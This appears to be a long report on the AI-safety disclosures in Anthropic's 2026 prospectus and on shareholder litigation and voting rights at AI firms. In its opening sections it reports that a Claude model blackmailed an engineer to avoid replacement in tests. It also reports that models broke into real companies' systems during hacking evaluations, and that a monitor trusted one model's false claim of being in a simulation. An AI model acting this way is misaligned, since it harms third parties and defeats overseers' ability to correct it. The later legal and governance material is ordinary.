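The delayed training was the main new fact about safety. Anthropic delayed pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, because it wanted better protection for the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. The delay also mattered financially, and Anthropic told investors that such pauses could postpone revenue and let competitors get ahead.

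The passage on blackmail contained less information than Anthropic had already published. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test set in a fictional office, where the model read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84 percent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few other options. By May 2026, The Jerusalem Post had reported that other developers' models had behaved similarly and that Anthropic blamed training text, including fiction about AI systems trying to preserve themselves.

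The wording of that passage also matters legally. CBS News reported that it described behaviour models could show, while Diario Popular reported that it described behaviour Anthropic had observed. If Anthropic had presented behaviour it had already seen as only a possibility, it would have been open to the half-truth argument that investors made against Facebook. By Diario Popular's account, Anthropic avoided this by disclosing what it had seen.

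The passages on AI research followed the same pattern. Anthropic told investors that Claude writes code, runs experiments, generates training data and helps evaluate the safety of later models. It warned that a flaw in one model could pass to its successors and be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that progress might leave too little time to test new models. But its August risk report had already included scores from a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. An unreleased model scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for the earlier Mythos Preview, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Readers would have learned more about how close the danger was from the August report than from what Anthropic told investors.

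The voluntary reports are also incomplete. Anthropic removed parts of its risk report on Mythos Preview because they might help people misuse the model or were commercially sensitive. Section 11 gives investors no right to see the removed text. They could get it only through discovery, if they had grounds to sue.

The warning about insurance is general, but it may be the most useful safety warning for shareholders. Anthropic wrote that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If so, the cost would fall first on the company and its shareholders, and then on the victims once the company's money ran out.

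### Three accounts of the same break-ins

Anthropic first described the break-ins on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into an invented company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did.

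The model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

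Members of Congress asked whether these were the only cases. Anthropic replied on 24 August, but a follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, listed that question among those it had not fully answered. On 9 September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It found no others of similar severity after searching about 481 million transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported another break-in in August, which is not among these four. It happened in a test where the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

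| | July report | September assessment | Prospectus, as the press reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three | Four | Four |
| Why the models were online | A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner | A misconfiguration in the partner's tests | The partner's error, contrary to instructions |
| Why they attacked | Closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values | Biased reasoning and recklessness | No evidence that they tried to evade oversight |
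| Incident described in most detail | All three | Mythos 5 and the booby-trapped package | A model that used a stored password to take control of a system |

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that a model had gained administrator access to an outsider's system, collected more passwords, changed settings and read someone's personal information. It said the sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours. The disclosure was quite frank and, unlike Facebook's warning about misuse of data, described past events.

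According to Hindustan Times' summary, the prospectus attributes the error to the partner. This explanation is more favorable to Anthropic than the one the company published in September. In July, Anthropic had written that measures on both sides could have prevented the incidents, and that it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own.

In September Anthropic had also withdrawn its first interpretation of the models' behaviour. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic had taken this at face value. When researchers reran the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. One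 of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning.

Hindustan Times and Diario Popular mention none of these findings in their accounts of the prospectus. Both appear to describe the January incident, which Anthropic had studied least.

An investor would still struggle to sue successfully over the difference. Courts judge a prospectus against everything the public could already find out, and the September assessment was on Anthropic's website, so publishing it probably protected the company. But many investors may not have known it existed. Hindustan Times, drawing on Reuters, said Anthropic had not previously disclosed the incidents.

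### The critics and the company's answer

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, read Anthropic's prospectus closely and concluded that the company had played down the danger "quite a lot". He thought the company wanted credit for its mission while sounding as much like an ordinary business as possible. He noted that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and only in the passive voice.

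Mowshowitz has a point about the grammar. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a passage in which the danger arises if AI systems are "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate" with great autonomy, with no mention of who would allow it. He also thought Anthropic had played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, although it did disclose one, the month-long delay.

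Some Anthropic staff use much stronger language. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, said in September that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10 percent, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He added that the risk from current models was low. The State of AI, a newsletter, argued before the filing that this left Anthropic's lawyers with no good option, because every future plaintiff could quote Hubinger's terms if the lawyers used them, and a senior employee would already be on record contradicting anything milder.

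Anthropic chose the milder wording for its prospectus, and this probably will not hurt it much in court. The prospectus does warn of existential risk, a probability estimate like Hubinger's is an opinion, and Anthropic had not adopted his figure. Investors could also have found his estimate in the newspapers.

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, published the "MisAnthropic Statement". It accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI might escape human control. It also accused the company of weakening its safety commitments and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported that at least 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed. The number later passed 1,000, according to the Center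 for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development.

The complaint about commitments concerned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Until February 2026, the company had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, even if competitors carried on. It then dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) pointed out that the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct and involved no technical test of its models. The statement also did not identify a hidden fact, since Anthropic had revised the policy publicly and investors could take the change into account.

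The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed, said that Anthropic's leaders warned about self-improving AI in public but boasted of it to prospective investors in private as a "competitive advantage". But Anthropic made both points publicly in its prospectus. According to Mint, the company described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The Center for AI Safety quoted another passage, in which the company said that faster development was "strengthening our leadership position". Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to complete this loop. An investor who read all of it would have found both the plan and the warning about it. This is awkward for a company that promotes itself as safety-focused, but securities law does not forbid a company to pursue a strategy it calls dangerous.

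Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment on the statement. In September, it answered similar accusations from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned, by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy. This did little to address critics' complaint that Anthropic had weakened the policy.

### SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta

SpaceX's prospectus had more than 250 pages, 38 of them risk factors, according to Boston 25 News. Those 38 pages had to cover rockets and satellite internet as well as AI. Page count alone is a poor measure of how much a company disclosed, and Mowshowitz found much of Anthropic's text repetitive.

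How much a company had published before matters more. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the safety report that its main rivals usually issue, and added a short one only in August. If a developer chooses to publish little, a prospectus can add more to public knowledge, but outsiders also have less to check it against. Anthropic is also a customer of SpaceX's AI arm, which it agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms extending into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

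Alphabet and Meta have been publicly traded throughout the AI boom, so their annual reports show what companies disclose under the ordinary rules. In its report for 2018, Alphabet began to warn that products using AI could raise ethical, technological and legal problems and so hurt its brands and revenue. Meta's report for 2024 included a section on the risk that its AI projects would not succeed and listed many possible problems, including misinformation, bias and harmful content. Shareholders could learn from these passages that AI might cause problems, but not what the companies' own tests had found.

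Disclosures about AI risk in annual reports are similar. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) examined more than 30,000 filings by over 7,000 American companies. The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4 percent in 2020 to more than 43 percent in 2024. Legal and competitive risks were mentioned most often, and many passages were generic or lacked detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

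In 2026 Alphabet and Meta both had incidents like Anthropic's, in which their models broke into other companies' systems. On 5 August Meta said that its Muse model had entered another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, again because of a misconfiguration. On 18 September Google, which Alphabet owns, disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked about the incidents, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI and Anthropic, both private at the time, had disclosed their incidents in July.

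Size partly explains how a listed company can be slower to disclose. Alphabet takes in more than $350 billion a year, most of it from advertising, so it can plausibly say that three break-ins during tests would not matter to a reasonable investor. The same events are more likely to be material to Anthropic, which has far lower revenue and depends on customers who trust Claude with their systems. A disclosure test based on importance to investors therefore gives the largest companies the least reason to report a given incident.

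### A delay announced in an essay

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

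He also disclosed that the company had:

- paused the general release of new advanced models, at the price of what he called "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*;
- put off the full internal use of another advanced model while it did more testing, as UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reported;
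- found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, a scale he considered typical of the industry now that AI can search for them.

The news coverage attributed all this to the essay and mentioned no report to the SEC. Form 8-K has no item for a delayed product, though a company may choose to report one under "other events". The main rule that applied was probably Regulation FD, which forbids companies to give material news to selected investors before everyone else. In 2013, after the chief executive of Netflix had posted viewing figures on his personal Facebook page, the SEC concluded that a company can release news through such channels if it has told investors in advance where to look.

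It isn't clear whether this was the delay that Anthropic had already described in its prospectus. Both delays concerned the pre-training of a new model and were meant to guard against theft. The October account gave the length as "more than a month" and the November one as "at least six weeks". If they were the same delay, investors knew the essentials before they bought. If Anthropic decided on a second delay, the date of that decision matters, because courts applying Section 11 assess the registration statement as it stood when it took effect in mid-November.

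The 18,000 security issues raise a similar question. Anthropic's prospectus warned that hackers might steal its data. If Anthropic already knew the number of issues, an investor could argue that the general warning should have included it. Anthropic could reply that it had fixed the issues, that many were probably minor, and that any large software company would find thousands. A court would need to know how serious the issues were.

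Nobody is likely to sue over the delay for now. Anthropic's shares rose 8 percent to $99 after the announcement, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Other news may have contributed, and one day's price is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. But companies that hide safety delays usually do so because they expect investors to punish them, and here investors apparently did not.

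If the SEC adopts the changes it proposed in 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX could report every six months and would probably not have to include risk factors in their regular reports until the annual reports they file in 2032. After Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, the SEC might not require another full list of risks from the company for years, unless it registered another sale of shares.

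## Can shareholders of a listed AI developer still sue?

SpaceX is liable under Section 11 if its prospectus misled the people who bought its shares, but its bylaws bar them from suing as a class. The bylaws also rule out juries and send some claims to arbitration, where a paid private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. Until September 2025, the SEC discouraged companies from listing with terms like these.

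### How the SEC changed its policy

A company cannot sell shares to the public until its registration statement takes effect. By default that happens 20 days after filing, but in practice companies postpone the date and then ask the SEC to "accelerate" it so they can sell when the market suits them. Before agreeing, the SEC's staff must consider the public interest and the protection of investors.

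For decades, a company that required its shareholders to arbitrate could not count on the SEC staff's agreement. Carlton Fields' *SEC Rearranges Score for Declaring Registrations Effective* describes the staff's practice as long-standing, opaque and never formally adopted. The private equity firm Carlyle put an arbitration clause in its draft prospectus in January 2012 and dropped it within weeks, after the staff and several senators objected.

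The SEC ended the practice on 17 September 2025 by a vote of 3 to 1, according to Weil's *The SEC's New Policy Statement Regarding Effectiveness Of Registration Statements* (2025). Under the SEC's *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements* (2025), the staff look only at whether the company has adequately disclosed the clause. The same reasoning applies to listed companies that add a clause later.

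The SEC's argument rests on how the Supreme Court has read the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which tells courts to enforce written agreements to arbitrate. The securities statutes void any agreement to waive compliance with them, and in 1953 the Court held that this protected an investor's right to go to court. It abandoned that view in 1987 and 1989, in disputes between brokers and their customers, deciding that investors can waive their right to go to court but not the duties that the statutes impose. Then in *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), an antitrust case, it enforced an arbitration clause even though a restaurant pursuing its claim individually would have spent more on proving it than it could win.

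This argument has a gap, because the decisions of the 1980s relied partly on the SEC's power to supervise the arbitration system that brokers used, and the agency has no such power over arbitration between a company and its shareholders. The SEC acknowledged the difference but concluded that later decisions had made it irrelevant, and the present Court would probably agree. The SEC also conceded that arbitration clauses could deter some investors from suing, and took no position on whether a court would enforce any particular clause.

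### What SpaceX's bylaws require

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Under its bylaws, arbitration is the second of three steps for shareholder claims, though Fortune (2026) described the bylaws as sending every claim to arbitration. Weeks before the listing, Fortune quoted a letter whose writers knew of no major American company that had gone public on such terms.

1. Almost any dispute between a shareholder and SpaceX must go to the Texas Business Court in Houston, a state court that began hearing cases in 2024. This includes claims under federal securities law, and claims against directors, officers, Elon Musk as controlling shareholder, and the banks that sold the shares. A judge decides without a jury.
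2. If a final judgment establishes that the Business Court cannot hear the claim, the shareholder must arbitrate in Houston under the expedited rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). One arbitrator decides claims of up to $5 million, and three decide larger ones.
3. If a court refuses to enforce the arbitration clause, the claim goes to the federal court in Houston, or to the ordinary state courts there if the federal court has no jurisdiction.

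Shareholders may not bring a class action or combine their claims in the Business Court or in arbitration, though SpaceX may choose to combine them. A law firm writing on Mondaq interprets the ban as applying in every forum, including the courts at the third step.

Companies had used bylaws to choose a court before. In *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld clauses that send claims under the 1933 Act to federal court. As The D&O Diary's *SpaceX's IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026) explains, companies wanted to avoid defending the same case in state and federal court at once. SpaceX's bylaws go beyond choosing a court and are meant to stop shareholders from suing as a class.

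### Two claims under these bylaws

Suppose Northmere, the fictional maker of the bill-paying agent, had gone public with the same bylaws as SpaceX. It stated in both its prospectus and its first annual report that its tests had found no way to make the agent misdirect a payment. A newspaper then publishes the 31 failures, and the shares fall from $50 to $40.

Ana bought 100 shares in the offering at $50 and sold them at $40. Under Section 11 she can claim up to $1,000 without proving that anyone meant to deceive her. The 1933 Act allows state courts to hear such claims, so hers goes to the Business Court. Her case would be heard in open court, but she and every other buyer would have to sue individually.

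Ben bought 1,000 shares on the exchange after the annual report. He has a Rule 10b-5 claim worth $5,000 after the statutory cap. Only federal courts can hear claims under the 1934 Act, so the Business Court cannot take his case. Read literally, the bylaws make him wait for a final judgment that the Business Court lacks jurisdiction before he can arbitrate, although he generally has only two years to sue after discovering the fraud. The company might agree to skip this step, or Ben might sue in federal court and let the judge decide where the case belongs.

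If both won everything they asked for, Northmere would owe $6,000. In the earlier example, the class had lost $300 million.

### What the public would stop seeing

Neither Ana nor Ben is likely to sue. An expert who could separate the effect of the news from that of the rest of the market would cost far more than $5,000, and few lawyers would take such a case for a share of the winnings. A pension fund that had lost $20 million could still afford to sue. So the bylaws would reduce the number of investor suits without ending them, and a company could settle each one quietly, without the judge's approval that a class settlement needs.

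Arbitration also closes off most of the ways earlier cases made documents public. Outsiders cannot attend the hearings. SpaceX's arbitrators must keep a transcript and give written reasons, but nobody has to publish either. The bylaws also require both sides to file any court challenge to the result under seal where the law allows. The ICC's expedited procedure lets an arbitrator refuse requests for documents. Cape Fear Advisors, in *The Three Layer Cake*, a newsletter critical of SpaceX's governance, also points to the limited discovery.

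The Business Court is more open, since its hearings and judgments are normally public. But SpaceX's bylaws apply the 1995 act's limits on discovery there too. Courts had disagreed about whether the act's freeze on discovery applies in state courts, and SpaceX settled that question in its own favour by contract.

Thousands of shareholders could in theory file separate arbitrations and leave SpaceX with very large fees. Lawyers interviewed by Jarvis (2026), in *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, thought the number of arbitrations might become impractical. The bylaws include rules to limit this. SpaceX normally pays the arbitrators, but if shareholders file more than three similar claims within three years, all but the first must wait until that one is over. The shareholders then pay half the fees and get them back only if they win on every claim.

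According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*, this design has a drawback for SpaceX because the result of the first case does not bind anyone else, whereas a class settlement would end nearly all the claims at once.

The bylaws bind shareholders but not governments, so the SEC, federal prosecutors and state attorneys general can still investigate SpaceX and sue it in the usual courts. Employees can also still report the company to the SEC. A waiver therefore makes public enforcement more important, at a time when the SEC is bringing fewer cases.

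### Will courts enforce the waivers?

No court had ruled on SpaceX's bylaws when National Law Review summarised an interview about them with Mohsen Manesh, a University of Oregon law professor who studies shareholder arbitration. He expects shareholders to struggle to argue that they never agreed to the terms. Corporate law treats bylaws as a contract that people accept by buying shares, whether or not they read it, and he thinks this applies to people who buy on the exchange as well as in the offering. Some scholars dispute this. Ann Lipton, another law professor, called such agreement "manufactured consent" in the title of a 2016 article.

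The Supreme Court's decisions on the Federal Arbitration Act strongly support the class waiver in arbitration, but not the one that applies in the Business Court, because the act protects only agreements to arbitrate. Manesh thinks shareholders could argue that the Business Court waiver is unconscionable, that it violates public policy, or that the securities statutes forbid it.

The last of these looks difficult. Since the 1980s the Court has held that the statutes protect investors' substantive rights, and a class action is a procedure. Shareholders could answer that Congress must have expected securities class actions to continue, because it wrote detailed rules for them in 1995, but Congress could have expected them without guaranteeing them.

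State law may give shareholders more room. Texas passed Senate Bill 29 in 2025, partly to attract companies, and it lets companies choose the forum for lawsuits and waive jury trials. The Texas Lawbook's list of the new powers does not include class waivers, so SpaceX would have to persuade a court that ordinary contract law is enough to support a class waiver.

Ana's claim would raise this question directly, because Section 11 cases go to the Business Court. Manesh also considers a prospectus claim the most interesting test. Ben's claim would raise the easier question of whether an arbitration clause in a company's bylaws is valid.

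Defenders of the bylaws stress predictability and cost. The Mondaq article, by lawyers who draft arbitration clauses for businesses, describes SpaceX's system as part of a wider move towards simpler procedures and less exposure to class actions. According to National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026), SEC chairman Paul Atkins described the 2025 policy as one of the first steps in his plan to "make IPOs great again". Defenders can also cite the old criticism that class settlements pay some shareholders with other shareholders' money, but that criticism does not address what the suits bring to light.

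Few companies have followed SpaceX. Manesh knew of only one other company, Zion Oil & Gas, that had adopted an arbitration bylaw since the SEC's change. It had also moved to Texas. He thought the legal uncertainty and opposition from large investors such as CalPERS, the California state pension fund, might explain why so few had done so.

### Suits on the company's behalf

In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues directors or executives on behalf of the company, and any money recovered goes to the company. The Delaware suit against Meta's directors over privacy was a derivative suit. A similar suit could allege that an AI developer's directors ignored warnings about dangerous test results. The shareholder would not have to show that the company had misled investors.

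Senate Bill 29 lets a Texas company require shareholders to own up to 3 percent of its shares before bringing these suits. SpaceX chose the full 3 percent, which was worth more than $53 billion at the offering price. The Texas Lawbook concluded that hardly anyone except Musk and the largest institutions could sue. A threshold of a few million dollars would be enough to keep out people who buy a few shares in order to sue.

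### Delaware's rules and Anthropic

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters report. Its directors must weigh investors' interests against a wider public good.

Delaware limits how far a company's charter and bylaws can restrict where shareholders sue. An older statute protects their ability to bring claims under state corporate law in Delaware's courts. Section 115(c), an amendment that took effect on 1 August 2025, covers other claims, including those under federal securities law. It lets a company choose the forum for these claims only if shareholders can still sue in at least one court in Delaware with jurisdiction. Neither statute mentions arbitration, but National Law Review reports that their legislative history shows lawmakers intended to prevent it.

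It is unclear whether Delaware can do this, and the SEC took no position on the question. The Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that single out arbitration, even indirectly. Manesh argues that Delaware could get around this because a corporation's charter is a contract to which the state itself is a party, so if Delaware has not agreed to arbitration, there is no agreement for the federal act to enforce. The theory is clever but untested, and a court might see it as just another way for a state to disfavour arbitration.

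Section 115(c) is about where shareholders can sue. It does not clearly stop a Delaware company from asking them to give up class actions in court.

Anthropic's shareholders can probably still bring class actions. The company's published prospectus drew close attention to its control by insiders. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compares the seven drafts, found that a late one gave the seven founders a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote. A separate trust elects most of the board. Neither this comparison nor the Reuters report mentions a class-action waiver or compulsory arbitration, and such a term in so large an offering would probably have attracted comment, as SpaceX's did. Like many Delaware companies, Anthropic may require shareholders to bring claims under the 1933 Act in federal court.

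Derivative suits are also much easier to bring in Delaware, which sets no minimum holding for ordinary ones. To enforce a listed public benefit corporation's duty to balance the public good against profit, shareholders need to own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Anthropic could change its terms later. Legal 500 reports that in October 2026 Atlas Energy Solutions asked its shareholders to approve a move from Delaware to Texas, citing the risk of litigation as one reason. If Anthropic's board proposed such a move, the founders' votes might be enough to pass it.

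### Suits since the listings

No investor appears to have sued either company over its safety statements by early December 2026. Anthropic's shares closed 17 percent above the offering price on their first day and fell more than 9 percent on the next, during a wider sell-off in AI stocks, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Shares Plunge Over 9% After Record IPO Debut*. That fall gives investors little basis for a fraud suit, because no news had contradicted the company's statements.

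SpaceX sold its shares at $135, and they reached $225.64 within days before falling back. Someone who bought at the peak would need to bring a claim under Rule 10b-5 to recover losses above the offering price, and the bylaws require such claims to go to arbitration.

States have acted first. In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX under their consumer protection laws over sexual images, some of them of children, that people had made with its Grok AI system. They allege that the company lacked proper safeguards and overstated the safety of its AI products, according to RTTNews' *Virginia And Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok AI Images* (2026). SpaceX says that it watches for accounts that try to create banned material and reports them to the police. An investor could use the states' allegations in a suit over the prospectus, but would also have to show that Grok's safety mattered to the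 value of a company that earns money from rockets and satellites. Buyers in the offering have until June 2029 at the latest to bring such a claim.

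## Can large investors obtain risk information for themselves?

Large shareholders can press a company for information without suing it. They can put a question to a vote, inspect some of its records, negotiate for regular reports when they invest, or win seats on its board. Exxon's shareholders tried votes and board seats between 2014 and 2024, and what they learned varied a good deal.

### What Exxon's shareholders learned

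Arjuna Capital and the non-profit As You Sow withdrew their 2014 proposal in return for reports from Exxon that New York later used as the basis for its fraud case. The reports contained little new data, since Exxon had already published most of the carbon prices in them, but they committed the company to specific statements about how it planned for climate rules.

In May 2017, Exxon shareholders cast about 62 percent of their votes for a proposal from New York State's pension fund and the Church of England's investment fund. The funds wanted Exxon to report every year on how policies to keep warming below two degrees would affect its business. A similar proposal had won 38 percent the year before. Exxon's board opposed the 2017 proposal and the vote was only advisory, but the company complied. In its *Energy & Carbon Summary*, published in February 2018, Exxon tested its reserves against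 outside researchers' two-degree scenarios and concluded that the reserves faced little risk. The report left out the carbon costs that planners used for individual projects, which became public at the New York trial.

In 2021 Engine No. 1, a hedge fund with about 0.02 percent of Exxon's shares, persuaded much larger investors, including BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, to support some or all of its candidates for Exxon's board. It won three of the twelve seats. That January, during the campaign, Exxon published its first estimate of the emissions from customers' use of its products, about 730 million tons for 2019. The three new directors could see internal plans, but directors have a duty to keep company information confidential. In October, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the board was debating whether to continue with large gas projects in Mozambique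 and Vietnam.

In January 2024 Exxon sued Arjuna and Follow This, a Dutch group, over a proposal asking the company to cut emissions faster. They withdrew it within two weeks, but Exxon kept the suit going. A federal judge in Texas ended the case in June, after Arjuna promised not to file such a proposal with Exxon again. The dispute produced no new information about climate risk, and small investors saw that filing a proposal could get them sued.

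### Shareholder proposals and the SEC

Under Rule 14a-8, an eligible shareholder can make a listed company print a proposal in its proxy statement, which the company sends to all shareholders before a vote. A shareholder qualifies by holding $25,000 of shares for a year or $2,000 for three years. The proposal can be up to 500 words long, and the company may leave it out on certain grounds, such as that it concerns ordinary business. Because the company distributes the proposal, the shareholder does not have to pay to reach the other voters (Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*).

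Shareholder proposals rarely bind the board, even when they pass. Shareholders often file them to start a negotiation and withdraw them once the company offers something. The SEC now cites this as a reason to abolish Rule 14a-8, arguing that high withdrawal rates suggest people use the rule to extract compromises, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026). But this bargaining is much of the rule's value to outsiders who want to learn about risks. Exxon's 2014 reports, for example, came from a proposal that never went to a vote.

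Until November 2025, the SEC's staff decided most disputes over whether a company could leave out a shareholder proposal. After they stopped, a company needed only to declare that it had a valid ground for doing so. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) says the new procedure "effectively operated like a rubber stamp". Shareholders submitted 627 proposals for the 2026 season, 19 percent fewer than the year before. Proposals on social issues, which usually include those on AI, fell by a third to 141. Shareholders brought six lawsuits over excluded proposals, after decades with almost none. Three settled, two ended largely in the companies' favor and one in the shareholder's.

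On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8*, argued that Congress never gave the agency authority over which matters shareholders may vote on, and that states should decide. In July he had complained that one person was behind about 41 percent of the proposals that reached a vote, and that only 8 percent of that person's proposals won a majority, according to EIN Presswire's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*.

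The argument that Rule 14a-8 exceeds the SEC's authority is surprising, since the rule dates from 1942. A&O Shearman points out that if the rule exceeds that authority now, it presumably has for decades, and that the question will probably end up in court. In EIN Presswire's *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, supporters urged the agency to keep the rule and consider milder changes first. On 1 December, McRitchie published talking points in *Lobby Day* (2026) for people asking Congress to oppose the change.

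Without the rule requiring companies to print shareholders' proposals, a shareholder could still raise a proposal at the meeting, but would have to prepare and send out separate voting materials unless state law or the company's bylaws said otherwise. That would cost far more than most churches or small funds could pay. Delaware does not generally require companies to print shareholders' proposals. Texas lets listed companies refuse proposals from anyone with less than $1 million of shares or 3 percent of the votes. National Law Review reported that before SpaceX listed, SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, objected to the company's high thresholds for proposals.

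The change is unlikely to affect the 2027 season, and a few companies may keep the old system voluntarily. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

### How investors have voted on AI

Arjuna, which had pressed Exxon in 2014, filed proposals a decade later asking Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet to report on the risk that their AI tools would spread misinformation. Other investors have asked about bias, board oversight and misuse by governments.

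| Meeting | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour | Founders' share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | About 21% | Very small |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Board committee on AI | About 10% | About a tenth (Jeff Bezos) |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | About 17% | About 61% (Mark Zuckerberg) |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | About 18% | About 51% (Larry Page and Sergey Brin) |
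| Alphabet, 2025 | Report on AI bias against religious or political views | 0.46% | About 51% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on misuse of its AI and cloud services | Over 26% | Very small |

The Alphabet figure for 2025 comes from PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI*.

The founders of Meta and Alphabet hold special shares that carry ten votes each, so the raw percentages understate support among other investors. Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta's shares. If he cast all his votes against the 2024 proposal, a little over half of the other votes were in favour.

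In June 2026, a group of more than 40 investors failed to get Alphabet to report on how it monitors governments' use of its AI and cloud services. They managed $1.15 trillion between them but held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05 percent of the company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, supported their proposal against the board's advice (Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). The nine other shareholder proposals also failed. One of them, which asked for an equal vote for every share, won 31 percent of the vote but would have won an estimated 96 percent without the founders' class of shares, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis from a data company.

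Founder control does not explain every defeat, because the Microsoft and Amazon proposals also lost. But investor pressure on Microsoft is growing. Investors refiled the misuse proposal for the meeting on 8 December 2026 with more than $300 million of shares behind it, up from $80 million a year earlier, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Microsoft's board recommended voting against it and the three other shareholder proposals on the ballot (*Microsoft Aktie*, 2026).

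In the proposals in the table, investors asked about harms they could already read about in the news, and never asked a company to publish its tests for dangerous capabilities. The "ordinary business" exclusion may be the reason, because a request for particular test results looks more like managing the company than a request for a report on policy does.

A proposal that shareholders vote down can still identify a risk that later costs them a great deal. Meta pushed back for years against shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

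### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic and SpaceX

Anthropic has five classes of shares. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and belongs to Founder LLC, a company whose seven members are Anthropic's founders. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of them control the result (Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*).

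Each founder also owns ordinary shares carrying about 1.6 percent of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together, the seven founders can therefore cast about 61 percent. If they all opposed a proposal that every other shareholder supported, it would fail with about 39 percent, though the result could embarrass the company. According to the prospectus, Class A buyers cannot swing a vote "regardless of how they vote".

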